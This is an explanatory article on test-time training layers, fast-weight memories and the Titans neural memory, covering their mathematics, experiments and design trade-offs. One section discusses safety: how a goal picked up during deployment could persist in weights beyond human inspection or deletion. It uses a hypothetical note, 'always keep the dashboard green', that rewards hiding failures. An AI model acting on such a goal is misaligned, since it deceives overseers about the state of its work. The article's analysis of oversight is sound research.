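# Test-time training layers and neural memory modules that update at inference

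## Notes, weights and memories written while a model runs

Test-time training layers and neural memory modules are parts of a neural network whose weights keep changing while the network is in use. Most language models have no such parts. They predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, using weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets in training and then leaves unchanged. During an episode, which is one run on a single task or conversation from start to finish, the model also has a context containing the user's messages, any documents and its own output so far. When the episode ends, the software discards the context and the next episode starts from the same weights, so nothing carries over. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a system with two memories, with the weights storing what the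 model learned in training and the context storing what it has just read.

The simpler of the two familiar ways to carry information from one episode to a later one is to save text. For example, a coding assistant finds out that a project's tests only run on Linux and writes this to a file, which the software puts into the context the next time. We call text carried over this way notes. The post *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* points out that such memories are convenient because the model has to make an explicit tool call to write one and people can edit them however they want. Much of the work on continual learning, the problem of getting models to keep learning, also goes into notes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats the problem as a matter of managing the context.

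The other way is more training. A developer collects examples, measures the model's error on them, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error (gradient descent). The lesson then applies in every later episode and takes up no room in the context. But new training tends to damage old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The AI news publication Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, calls the problem notoriously hard and cites some evidence that larger models may suffer worse from it. Safety training has no special protection because it is stored in the same weights as everything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that there is "no firewall" around it.

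A third kind of memory combines features of the other two. The model changes some of its own weights during the episode, in response to the text it is processing. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model stripped of every component that looks back at earlier tokens. Without those components, the model can only predict which token usually follows the current one. Test-time training lets it learn from the text as it processes it. The model predicts the second token from the first, measures its error, and adjusts its weights. When it predicts the third token, its weights contain some information about the first, which it could not otherwise have used.

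### What a layer carries from token to token

Some layers of a language model have to bring in information from earlier in the text. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced test-time training layers for language models, describes every layer that uses earlier text as having a hidden state, a rule for updating that state and a rule for producing output from it. The hidden state is whatever the layer carries from one token to the next. In an older recurrent network, it is a vector of fixed length, say a thousand numbers, which the network overwrites at every token.

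Attention, the mechanism in most current models, keeps much more. It computes three vectors from each token: a key (the address to write under), a value (the content to write) and a query (the address to read from). Suppose a document contains the sentence "Okafor's office is room 412". At "412" the layer might produce a key that amounts to "where Okafor's office is" and a value that amounts to "412". When the words "Okafor's office is room" appear again pages later, the query at that point resembles the stored key, and the layer returns the stored value. Real vectors rarely have such clear meanings, but they are used in the same way. Attention keeps every key and value in a list, the KV cache, and compares each new query with the whole list. The list gains one entry per token, so each token takes more computation to process than the one before.

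Fast weights hold the same pairs in a space that does not grow. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give the simplest version. Leaving out an optional transformation of the keys and queries, the layer starts with a matrix W full of zeros, and at each token t it writes and then reads:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

Here v, k and q are the value, key and query, and y is the output. For example, storing the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 7) under the key (0, 1) gives W the rows (3, 2) and (5, 7). The query (1, 0) then returns (3, 5) exactly, because the two keys are at right angles. But at most two keys made of two numbers can be at right angles to each other, so a third key must overlap at least one of them. If the value (10, 0) is added under the key (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns (9, 5). The first value is still stored,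 but the output now also includes 0.6 times the third value.

In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) state that a layer whose keys have d numbers will make retrieval errors if it stores more than d associations. Their remedy is the delta rule. The layer first reads out what W currently returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that result and the new value, scaled by a strength it computes from the token. This lets the layer correct an old entry, whereas plain addition would add the new value on top of the old one.

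The numbers in W are fast weights, because the model changes them as it reads. The matrices that turn a token into its key, value and query are slow weights, which stay fixed after training. Learning therefore happens in two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is the series of updates to W, such as the thousands of small changes made while the model reads one contract. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets the slow weights and, in many designs, the starting value of W. Sun and colleagues write that, from the perspective of the outer loop, W is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". W can be called both weights and state because the layer multiplies by it and its values depend on what the model has just read.

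A toy model from Tandon and colleagues shows that the ability to learn from text during a run depends largely on the outer loop, the earlier training that sets the starting weights. When they trained the model in the standard way, without accounting for later weight changes, updating it on the text helped only slightly. When they trained the starting weights to do well after the updates, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention on sequences of 128 tokens.

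### Where the idea comes from

Fast weights are older than the language models that now use them. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection in a network a slow weight for long-term knowledge and a fast weight that decays towards zero. The fast weights formed a "temporary overlay" on the slow ones, and the same error signal changed both at different speeds. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, used two networks, the first of which learns to produce the weight changes of the second; the slow and fast weights described above follow that arrangement. Dynamic evaluation developed separately. Mikolov and colleagues proposed it for neural language models in 2010, and Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) developed it further in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*. The model predicts a segment of text, takes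 a gradient step on its error, and moves to the next segment. This needs no special layer, since the model's ordinary weights serve as fast weights. Schlag and colleagues later found that a newer method, linear attention, uses Schmidhuber's scheme. Ordinary attention passes its matching scores through a function called softmax, which sharpens them so that the best matches dominate. Linear attention removes softmax, so the layer can add each product of a value and a key to a running total, which is the matrix W, and discard the list of keys and values.

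That last result means fast weights are already in ordinary use. The open models Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 use a form of linear attention with a delta rule in three of every four blocks, and Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested what dynamic evaluation adds to them. On books of 32,000 tokens, one gradient step per 128 tokens cut the prediction error of models with ordinary attention by 5 to 8 per cent. The Qwen hybrids gained less than 1 per cent, presumably because their linear-attention layers were already doing that adaptation. Saka also checked what the gradient steps had stored. On eight benchmarks, models that could see only the last part of a document lost between 6 and 50 points, and first updating their weights on the whole document recovered none of the loss. The updates had stored style and vocabulary but no retrievable facts. These models had no outer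 loop to prepare them for such updates, so the result is a lower bound for designs that do have one.

### Form and lifetime

It is easy to assume that a memory in text is temporary and a memory in weights is permanent. The two properties are independent, and every combination exists:

| | Lasts one episode | Lasts across episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | the context | notes |
| Numbers | the KV cache; fast weights that the software resets | trained weights; a saved copy of fast weights, loaded again |

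A reset returns fast weights to their trained starting values, usually between one sequence and the next. A snapshot is a copy of the fast weights saved at one moment. The mathematics of W doesn't require a reset, so whoever runs the model decides how long a write lasts. Krause and colleagues let old updates fade by pulling the weights slightly back towards their trained values at every step. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) fit a weight change to each prompt, let the model answer, and restore the original weights after every sample.

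Resetting has a practical benefit, at least with the simpler methods. Rannen-Triki and colleagues ran a model through 100 books in a row. With fixed weights, its average error was 2.26 nats per token (lower is better). Adapting continuously from book to book reduced the error to 2.23, and adapting within each book but resetting at the start of the next reduced it to 2.20. Just after the start of a new book, the model that had never been reset often did worse than one that had not adapted at all, because it had specialised in the previous books. The method took gradient steps without selecting what to keep, and they expect better methods to close the gap between carrying everything forward and resetting.

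### Why it matters which memory holds a goal

Most of what a memory holds is harmless, such as a room number, a writing style or the layout of a codebase. A goal is different because it is a lasting tendency to steer towards some outcome across many situations. If a model picks up a goal in one episode and keeps it, what anyone can do about it depends on where it is stored.

A person who opens a notes file and finds the line "always keep the dashboard green" can see that it is a bad idea, because it rewards hiding failures, and can reword or delete it. If they delete it and there are no other copies, later episodes start without it. A note can influence the model only through words that somebody can check, although those words may be vague or misleading and the model may not follow them.

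Training can make a model follow a rule that is no longer in its prompt. In Saka's experiments, a model received a rule about triples of integers in its prompt and used it to label a set of examples. Saka then trained a small add-on set of weights so that the model would give the same labels without the rule. Over 100 games, the two models tested this way scored 0.83 and 0.88, against 0.84 and 0.88 with the rule in the prompt, and their scores on a standard test of school mathematics did not change. The retrained model's context contains judgements that follow the rule, but not the rule itself. A labelling rule is far from being a goal, but the result shows that training can move a sentence from the prompt into the weights and keep nearly all of its effect.

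Information is also harder to delete from weights than from notes. Hinton and Plaut taught a small network 100 random associations, then trained it on 5 new ones until the old ones had degraded. When they retrained it on just 10 of the original 100, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as the 10. Each association was spread over many connections, so moving the weights back toward their old values for some associations also helped the rest. The network was tiny, and the result can't be applied directly to modern language models, but it is a reason to doubt that training over something in the weights removes it the way deleting a line removes a note.

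*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of Subramani and Arike's series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argues that the risks of learning after deployment are much more severe when the updates are inscrutable and can take the model arbitrarily far from the version that its developers tested. It gives weight-based updates as the usual example of inscrutable ones, while allowing that some could turn out to be interpretable. Fast weights fit awkwardly into this picture. They have the form of a trained disposition and, under a reset, the lifetime of a conversation. "Is it a note or is it training?" is therefore too coarse a question to ask of a particular design, and six narrower ones do better:

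1. *Where does the write land?* A write to a separate matrix leaves the trained weights as they were. A write to weights that the model uses for everything can disturb anything, including its safety training.
2. *What drives it?* The model may choose to save something, a fixed rule may fire on every token, or a developer may start a training job. Only the first two happen without a person deciding.
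3. *How long does it last?* The answer may be a few thousand tokens, one episode, or until somebody intervenes.
4. *How many users or instances share it?* A bad write that stays in one conversation is a nuisance. In weights that serve a million people it is a different sort of event.
5. *Can a person read it?* Being able to open the file is not enough if the file is a matrix.
6. *Can it be undone?* Restoring an earlier copy is easy if somebody kept one. Taking out a single bad write and keeping the good ones that came after it is a harder thing to ask.

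## Test-time training layers

The delta rule is equivalent to one step of gradient descent that trains the matrix W to predict a value from its key. Sun and colleagues built their layers on this view. If each write is a training step, W can be the weights of any small network instead of a single matrix, and the layer's memory is whatever that network has learned from the text so far. They took the idea from language models. Ordinary training compresses a huge collection of text into a model's weights, so the same procedure on a smaller scale might compress one long document.

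### What happens at each token

The layer receives a vector x that represents the current token. It multiplies x by three matrices of slow weights to get the token's key k, value v and query q. The small network, f, has fast weights W, and the layer uses it in three steps:

1. It gives f the key and measures how far the output is from the value: ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖².
2. It moves W one step in the direction that reduces this error: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁), where η is the step size.
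3. It gives the updated f the query and passes the result on to the rest of the model: zₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ).

Researchers call the objective in step 1 key-value binding because it trains the fast weights to return a token's value when given its key. Only the outer loop trains the model to predict the next token. During training, it backpropagates the whole model's prediction error through the inner-loop updates and adjusts the three matrices so that the stored pairs are useful later.

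In the simplest version, f learns to reconstruct each token from a corrupted copy. Sun and colleagues instead learn the task in the outer loop, partly because not everything in a token may be worth remembering. Training therefore fixes in advance what kind of information the layer stores from the text it processes at inference.

Training also shapes the step size, η. For each token, the layer computes η by multiplying a base rate by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. If that number is close to 0, the token barely changes W. This is the closest the design comes to deciding what to save, but unlike a call to a note-taking tool, it produces no record that a person could read.

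Finally, training sets the starting weights, W₀, which are the same for every sequence.

### How one write damages another

A small example shows what this kind of memory does to its own contents. Let f be a plain 2 × 2 matrix, so f(k; W) = Wk, and let W₀ be all zeros. With a step size of 1/2, the update becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The first token has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value v₁ = (0, 1). W₀ returns (0, 0) for this key, so the error equals v₁. After the write, W₁ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Reading with k₁ now returns (0, 1), which is v₁.

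The second token has the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the value v₂ = (1, 0). W₁ already returns (0, 0.6) for this key, because k₂ overlaps k₁. The layer therefore writes the difference between v₂ and this output, (1, −0.6), which gives W₂ the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.64, −0.48). Reading with k₂ now returns (1, 0), but the second write has damaged the first, so reading with k₁ returns (0.6, 0.64) instead of (0, 1).

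The damage equals the overlap between the keys, 0.6, times the difference that the layer wrote. The matrix was large enough to store both pairs, since one with the rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) returns both values exactly. A learner that alternated between the pairs would approach that matrix, but the layer takes only one step per token and then moves to the next.

Removing a write is also more awkward than deleting a line from a file of notes, because later writes may depend on the one removed. Suppose someone kept a record of the first write and now subtracts it from W₂. That leaves the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.36, −0.48), and reading with k₂ returns (1, −0.6). If the first token had never appeared, the same read would have returned (1, 0). The results differ because the second write included a correction for the first, and the subtraction leaves that correction in place. Removing the first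 write cleanly would require going back to a snapshot from before it and processing the later tokens again.

### Sixteen tokens at a time

Each gradient depends on the W that the previous token produced, so the layer must process tokens one after another. This is slow on the chips that run these models, which are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. Sun and colleagues therefore group tokens into mini-batches of 16. The layer computes all 16 gradients in parallel, using the W from the end of the previous mini-batch, then adds them up in order.

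The drawback is that tokens in the same mini-batch do not correct for one another. If the two writes in the example fell into one mini-batch, the layer would compute both against W₀ and simply add them. Reading with k₁ would then return (0.6, 1) and reading with k₂ would return (1, 0.6), both slightly wrong. Sun and colleagues prove that a layer with a linear f is exactly linear attention when one batch covers the whole sequence and W₀ is zero, and they prove a similar result for ordinary attention. Smaller batches gave better predictions but ran more slowly, so they chose a batch size of 16 as a compromise. They also rearranged the arithmetic so that the layer computes the same outputs without building the intermediate versions of W, which made training more than five times faster.

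They tested two choices of f. In TTT-Linear, f is a square matrix, as in the example. In TTT-MLP, it is a two-layer network with a nonlinear function between the layers and a hidden layer four times as wide as the input. Both versions also rescale f's output to a standard size and add the input back in, which keeps the inner loop stable. Without those additions, and with mini-batches of one token, TTT-Linear is the same as DeltaNet, the delta-rule layer that Schlag and colleagues introduced.

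A matrix can change only what it returns for a key. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a nonlinear memory, such as the two-layer version, can also change the features it uses to recognise the key. The simple rule that predicts damage from the overlap of two keys then no longer holds, because the write has also changed which keys look alike.

### What the 2024 experiments found

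Sun and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared these models with a Transformer, the standard attention-based design, and with Mamba, then one of the most popular recurrent designs. The models are small by present standards and the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later work.

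At 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the Transformer performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT layers beat Mamba. The difference was clearest in books of 32,000 tokens. Later tokens should be easier to predict because the model has more text to go on, so its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it is effectively choosing between, should fall. Mamba's perplexity stopped falling after about 16,000 tokens, while the perplexity of TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP and the Transformer kept falling. With equal computation, TTT-MLP, which has a larger memory than TTT-Linear, did worse than it on short texts and better on long ones.

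Measurements inside a model with 125 million parameters showed that the inner loop was learning. One gradient step reduced the error on the current token, though never to zero, and the advantage of the updated weights over W₀ grew as the sequence went on. In the middle layers, the error rose because the token vectors grew larger, but the updated weights' advantage over W₀ still increased.

A separate series of experiments started from linear attention and added the parts of TTT-Linear one by one, in models of the same size:

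| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 15.91 |
| with two unhelpful components removed | 15.23 |
| plus trained starting weights W₀ | 15.27 |
| plus rescaling and adding the input back in f | 14.05 |
| plus mini-batches of 16 tokens instead of one batch of 2,048 | 12.35 |
| plus a step size computed for each token | 11.99 |
| plus the surrounding architecture of Mamba | 11.09 |

Smaller mini-batches gave the largest improvement, lowering perplexity by 1.70. With one batch, W is always a single gradient step from W₀, whereas with batches of 16 the layer takes 128 steps over the same 2,048 tokens, and each step can build on the earlier ones. This is good evidence that the repeated learning matters, beyond the presence of an extra matrix. The last 0.90 has less to do with memory, since it came from placing the layer in Mamba's architecture, which mixes neighbouring tokens before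 they reach the layer. Training W₀ made perplexity very slightly worse, but the later versions would not train stably without it.

### Larger chunks

Speed was the main obstacle to using these layers. TTT-MLP looked efficient in Sun and colleagues' count of arithmetic operations, but it ran much more slowly on real hardware than the count suggested. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that layers that update every 16 to 64 tokens often use less than 5 per cent of a graphics chip's capacity, because the chip spends its time moving weights.

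One response was to split W across several processors on the chip, so that it rarely had to leave them. Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, adding TTT-MLP layers to an existing video model with 5 billion parameters. The model generated one-minute cartoons from more than 300,000 tokens of context, and human judges preferred them to those from other efficient designs. But it still ran 1.4 times slower and trained 2.1 times slower than the same model with Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule layer that also shrinks its old contents before each write. The judges preferred Gated DeltaNet for 18-second videos, which fits the earlier finding that a larger memory helps mostly with long inputs.

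Zhang and colleagues instead used far larger batches. Their design, LaCT (Large Chunk Test-Time Training), updates W once per chunk of 2,000 to 1 million tokens and uses up to 70 per cent of the chip's capacity. This made much larger memories practical. The fast weights made up 0.1 to 5 per cent of the model's parameters in earlier designs, and they reach 40 per cent in LaCT. Zhang and colleagues trained language models of up to 3 billion parameters on sequences of 32,000 tokens and adapted a video model with 14 billion parameters.

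Updating W in large chunks loses the order of the tokens within each chunk, because the update sums their gradients. In a language model, each token also reads the W from before its own chunk, since the updated W would contain information about later tokens. If a document gives Okafor's office number at the start of a 4,096-token chunk, the fast weights can't supply that number until the next chunk begins. LaCT therefore adds sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. The model can retrieve a fact from the window's keys and values at first, and only later, if at all, from W.

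LaCT also uses a different rule for writing. Its objective rewards f for an output that points in the same direction as the value, and does not measure the remaining error. If f were a plain matrix, the gradient of this objective would not depend on what W already holds, so the write would be plain addition again. LaCT's f is a nonlinear network, so old contents do affect new writes, but LaCT has no direct equivalent of the delta rule's correction. LaCT rescales W after every update to stop it from growing without limit.

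Its best-performing form also passes the combined gradient through Muon, which evens out the strength of the change in different directions. As a result, a token's step size controls only how much it counts relative to the rest of its chunk. A chunk of boilerplate should change W about as much as a chunk full of important facts, which weakens the layer's ability to leave W mostly unchanged when a chunk contains nothing worth saving.

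In language modeling, LaCT with a plain matrix memory did worse than a linear-attention layer that has a memory of the same size and updates at every token. It overtook such layers only with a larger, nonlinear memory and Muon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plain version did worse because text, unlike a set of images, does not come in natural chunks.

Two projects from 2026 try to recover what large chunks lose. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* keeps the large chunk but gives each token its own influence on the final W, including how much of that influence should have faded by the end of the chunk. The resulting models still found a number hidden in filler text more than 90 per cent of the time when the text was eight times longer than any in training. Loo and colleagues go back to updating at every token. Their method estimates all the gradients in a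 sequence at once, computes the W they imply, and uses it to improve the estimates, usually twice. A model of 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times faster this way than with TTT-MLP, but at only about a third of the speed of simpler recurrent designs.

### Whether the memory needs to be a network

The evidence is divided on whether a small network works better than a single matrix. If it doesn't, much of this effort would be unnecessary. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied one component at a time and found that a single nonlinear step in f helped, while deeper networks and normalisation inside f tended to make results worse. Rescaling, however, had been part of the second-largest improvement in the 2024 experiments. Their best design, trained with 1.45 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet, whose memory is a matrix.

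Loo and colleagues are more positive. Their two-layer memory beat Gated DeltaNet in most of their comparisons at 1.3 billion parameters, but its lead was much smaller than the gap between it and ordinary attention. On tests of retrieving items hidden in 4,000 tokens of text, it scored 53.8, against 50.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 78.1 for a Transformer.

For now, the widely used version stores its memory in a matrix. Gated DeltaNet, which makes up three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5, is TTT-Linear with fading and without the rescaling inside f. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, reports that removing these layers multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing the attention layers. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many Gated DeltaNet layers, but the model clearly depends on them. Using larger networks as memories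 is still mostly a research topic, and some of that research no longer uses separate layers. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) criticises designing such layers as replacements for attention and instead trains parts that a model already has.

### One memory for the whole model

In all the designs described so far, each layer has its own W that no other layer can read. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) lets all layers read and write one shared memory. In an ordinary model, information flows from early layers to late ones. With a shared memory, an early layer can also use what a late layer wrote during the previous chunk.

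The main version by Cai and colleagues divides the memory into a pool of small networks, 48 in a model with 124 million parameters and 96 in one with 760 million. For each read or write, a trained selector picks one network from the pool. As in LaCT, the model updates the networks once per chunk and has an attention window as long as a chunk, here 4,096 tokens. The researchers also trained comparison models with the same total memory, but gave each layer its own separate share. Sharing the pool across layers raised the average score on RULER, a collection of retrieval tests, from 12.8 to 15.5 in the smaller model and from 25.7 to 27.9 in the larger one.

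Nearly all of the larger model's average gain came from the 4,000-token tests, where its score rose from 45 to 54. A text of that length fits in a single chunk, so the model reads it with the starting weights, W₀, before it has written anything to memory. The improvement must therefore come mostly from the training of W₀. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, where the written memory should matter most, the shared version did slightly worse than the private one. The smaller model is better evidence for the idea because it gained at every length, most of all at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

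At 32,000 tokens, models of the larger size scored 8.6 with only the attention window, 10.2 with the shared memory added, and 23.6 with full attention. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the longest sequences in training, no design with a fixed-size memory did better than the window alone. In the smaller model, Cai and colleagues also blocked all writing to the memory while the model read books, and its average prediction error rose by only 0.008 nats per token. On this evidence, fast weights of this kind help far less with recalling specific facts than a complete list of keys and values does.

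### A hidden state that starts again each time

Sun and colleagues describe W as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", and their code implements it that way. The three matrices that produce keys, values and queries are registered as parameters of the layer, so the outer loop trains them and the software saves them with the model. W is not registered. For each sequence, the layer creates a new learner with the same W₀, updates it token by token, and stops using it when the sequence ends.

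Conversations therefore don't change the model's saved file. Simultaneous users share the model's slow weights, but each conversation has its own W. If one user gives the model a harmful document, it can affect the rest of that conversation, as it could through an ordinary context, but it can't affect other users or later conversations. Like a KV cache, a test-time training layer used this way carries nothing from one conversation to the next.

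W is still a set of weights as well as a state, and Loo and colleagues show both roles by writing each weight as W₀ + ΔW. W₀ comes from training, while ΔW is zero at the start of every sequence and contains everything the sequence has added. An operator who saved ΔW could load it at the start of a later conversation instead of resetting it to zero.

It's much less clear that the result would work well. The outer loop trains the slow weights only with memories that start at W₀ and last for one training sequence. Training never includes a memory carried over from another conversation, and the 2024 experiments did not test one. Cai and colleagues also reset their shared memory to its trained starting weights between sequences.

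The fast weights reset between sequences, but the reset does not limit how long a sequence can be. The main attraction of these layers is that the compute per token stays roughly constant as the text grows, and Sun and colleagues anticipated video models and robots with contexts of millions or even billions of tokens. If a company ran an assistant for a month as one unbroken sequence, the assistant's fast weights would not reset during that month.

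## Titans and its neural long-term memory

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) introduces a neural long-term memory, which is a small network with fast weights, like the layers of Sun and colleagues. The contents of those earlier layers don't fade with age, but a memory that runs for a long time without a reset needs to make room for new material. *Titans* therefore adds a gate that makes old contents fade. It also adds momentum, so that a write continues for a while after the token that started it.

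### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

A write begins with the squared error between a token's value and what the memory M returns for the token's key, as in a test-time training layer. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this error the token's surprise, because people tend to remember events that break their expectations. If M already returns something close to the value, the gradient is small and M hardly changes. In *Titans + MIRAS*, a post on Google's research blog, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) give the example of a memory that holds a summary of a financial report and then receives a picture of a banana peel, which produces a very large gradient.

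The gradient that Titans calls "surprise" depends on how far M is from returning one particular vector, not on whether the information is true or worth keeping. For example, a line of random characters can produce a larger gradient than a sentence saying that a deadline has changed.

The full rule has two lines:

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

S is the change that the layer adds to M, and it has the same shape as M. The layer computes three gates from each token x:

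- θ is the step size, which Sun and colleagues write as η. It sets how strongly the token's own surprise enters S.
- η is the momentum gate. It sets how much of the previous change carries over into this one. A value near 0 drops the previous change, which makes sense when the topic changes, and a value near 1 keeps nearly all of it.
- α is the forgetting gate. It sets how much of M the layer removes before it adds S. At 0 the layer keeps everything, and at 1 it removes everything.

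The outer loop trains the matrices that compute these gates, so a model could learn, for example, to raise α when one document ends and another begins.

In the equations, momentum mainly strengthens and prolongs a surprising write. Behrouz and colleagues added it for a slightly different purpose, to help the memory capture important tokens that arrive after a big surprise, when gradients can become tiny. Suppose one token produces a change of 1 unit, the tokens after it produce none, and η is 0.9. With no forgetting, M moves by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, until the total change approaches ten times the first write. The later tokens' keys and values enter S only through their own gradients, which momentum does not enlarge.

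### How long a write lasts

Suppose that α has the same value at every token, and leave momentum aside. If α is 0.001, each token leaves 0.999 of an earlier write in place, so after n tokens 0.999ⁿ of it remains. Small differences in α make a very large difference to this number:

| α at every token | Tokens until half the write remains | Share left after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | practically none |
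| 0.001 | 693 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 693,147 | 99% |

When α is 0.001, a write shrinks to half its size after about a page of text, and almost nothing of it remains after a long article. In a two-layer memory, the output for a query shrinks even faster because the weights of both layers shrink.

The gate α depends on the input, so a model can learn to retain a write for far longer than a typical value of α would suggest. If α stays close enough to 0 through 50,000 tokens of boilerplate, an earlier write barely shrinks, whereas a single token with α at 0.9 would remove 90% of it.

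In the main version of the rule, α is one number for the whole memory, so it can't fade one fact without fading the rest. It also fades the trained starting weights. Krause and colleagues let old updates fade by pulling the weights back towards their trained values, but Titans shrinks them towards zero. After 10,000 tokens with α at 0.001, only 0.005 per cent of each starting weight would remain, and nearly everything in M would come from the text the model had read.

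Setting α to 1 makes M equal to S, which still contains the surprise of earlier tokens unless η is 0, so the memory is not fully cleared. A snapshot of a Titans memory therefore has to include S as well as M, or the restored model would continue differently from the original.

### What the gates did in a trained model

Few studies have measured these gates. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) reports measurements from a small model that learns to choose actions from recorded examples. The model sees up to ten instructions, such as digits, waits for up to 100 steps, and then has to repeat the instructions in order. By then the instructions are far outside its attention window, so only the memory can supply them. The memory starts each episode from the same trained weights.

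In one successful run with a wait of 100 steps, α stayed at about 0.3. This memory updates once per chunk of steps, and 21 updates separated the first instructions from the moment of recall. Forgetting alone would have left 0.7²¹, or 0.056 per cent, of the first write. The model still repeated the instructions correctly, because one of the memory's parallel networks had learned to keep η at about 0.95, so S kept adding the early writes back into M while α removed them. With both gates fixed at these values and later writes ignored, the two equations give a first write about 1.3 times its original size after 21 updates.

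Waide and Lieck then removed momentum, and none of the models learned the task in the normal training time. With momentum, all five runs had succeeded at waits of about 50 steps, and two of five at about 100. After extra training, two models without momentum did learn the shorter task, and in both, α had fallen to about 0.05.

Slower forgetting did not help the memory survive waits longer than those in training. The models with and without momentum declined at about the same wait lengths. Waide and Lieck conclude that the most likely limit is interference, since every chunk changes the weights a little even when it contains nothing worth saving. Their best models trained on waits of up to 100 steps still made no mistakes at 175 steps, but their performance had dropped at 200 steps.

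Recall also depended on the cue. The model made no errors when each instruction came with a number and the same number appeared at recall, but it got more than half of the ten instructions wrong when it received only a signal to start. The memory returned an item when a query resembled the key it was stored under, and was much worse at replaying a list from the beginning.

### Three places to put the memory

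Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of combining the memory with attention.

In *memory as context*, the model splits the text into segments. Before it processes a new segment, it uses the segment's tokens to query the memory, which contains only earlier segments. It prepends the results to the segment and runs attention over both. If page 90 of a report mentions Okafor's office, the memory can supply something about it from page 3, which attention can use or ignore. The attention output then updates the memory, so attention also influences what the memory stores.

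In *memory as gate*, the memory and a sliding-window attention layer process the same input in parallel, and a learned gate combines their outputs. The attention layer gives exact access to recent tokens, while the memory keeps a fading record of older ones.

In *memory as layer*, the text passes through the memory first and then through sliding-window attention. Most models that combine recurrent layers with attention are arranged this way. This variant trained fastest of the three but usually scored lowest. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without any attention.

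All the Titans designs include "persistent memory", a set of trained vectors that the model puts in front of every input. These vectors hold general knowledge about the task. Like ordinary trained weights, they stay fixed while the model runs, whatever the user writes. The "long-term" memory is the part that learns from a conversation, and "long-term" here means over one long sequence.

### The reported results

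The models in the original experiments had between 170 million and 760 million parameters. The largest was trained on 30 billion tokens of text and the others on 15 billion, all in sequences of 4,000 tokens.

At 760 million parameters, the Titans memory without attention reached a perplexity of 20.0 on Wikipedia articles, against 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet, 24.2 for a test-time training layer and 25.2 for a Transformer. It averaged 51.5 per cent on eight tests of language understanding and common sense, about two points above Gated DeltaNet. The published average for the test-time training layer, 47.3 per cent, seems to be an error, since its eight scores average 49.4. With the corrected average, it trails Titans by about two points rather than four.

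The results on long texts were more striking. In needle tests, a model must find one item hidden in irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, four times the length used in training, the memory alone scored 96, 80 and 81 per cent on three versions of the test. Memory as context scored 98, 97 and 95 per cent, and the test-time training layer scored 88, 4 and 0 per cent. Behrouz and colleagues credit momentum and forgetting for the difference. These tests suit a memory driven by surprise, because the hidden item may be the only unusual thing in the text.

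The needle tests stop at 16,000 tokens. The claim that Titans works on more than 2 million tokens comes from BABILong, a benchmark in which a model has to combine several facts scattered through a very long document. A small Titans model with memory as context beat every other system in the comparison, including GPT-4 and a Llama model that had about 70 times as many parameters and could search the document. But Behrouz and colleagues had first trained the small model on the benchmark's tasks, and GPT-4 had no such training. The result shows that a specialised memory can pick out relevant facts in very long documents, but it is much weaker evidence that Titans would outperform GPT-4 on other kinds of long documents. The version of *Titans* published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 has a more modest abstract, which describes the models as "effective compared to baselines" and omits the 2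 million figure.

A further set of experiments changed one component at a time:

| Version | Perplexity | Long-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory without attention | 27.01 | 92.68 |
| without forgetting | 29.04 | 85.60 |
| without momentum | 28.98 | 87.12 |
| without the short convolution | 28.73 | 90.28 |
| with a single matrix as the memory | 28.49 | 85.34 |
| without persistent memory | 27.63 | 92.49 |
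| Memory as context | 26.67 | 97.95 |
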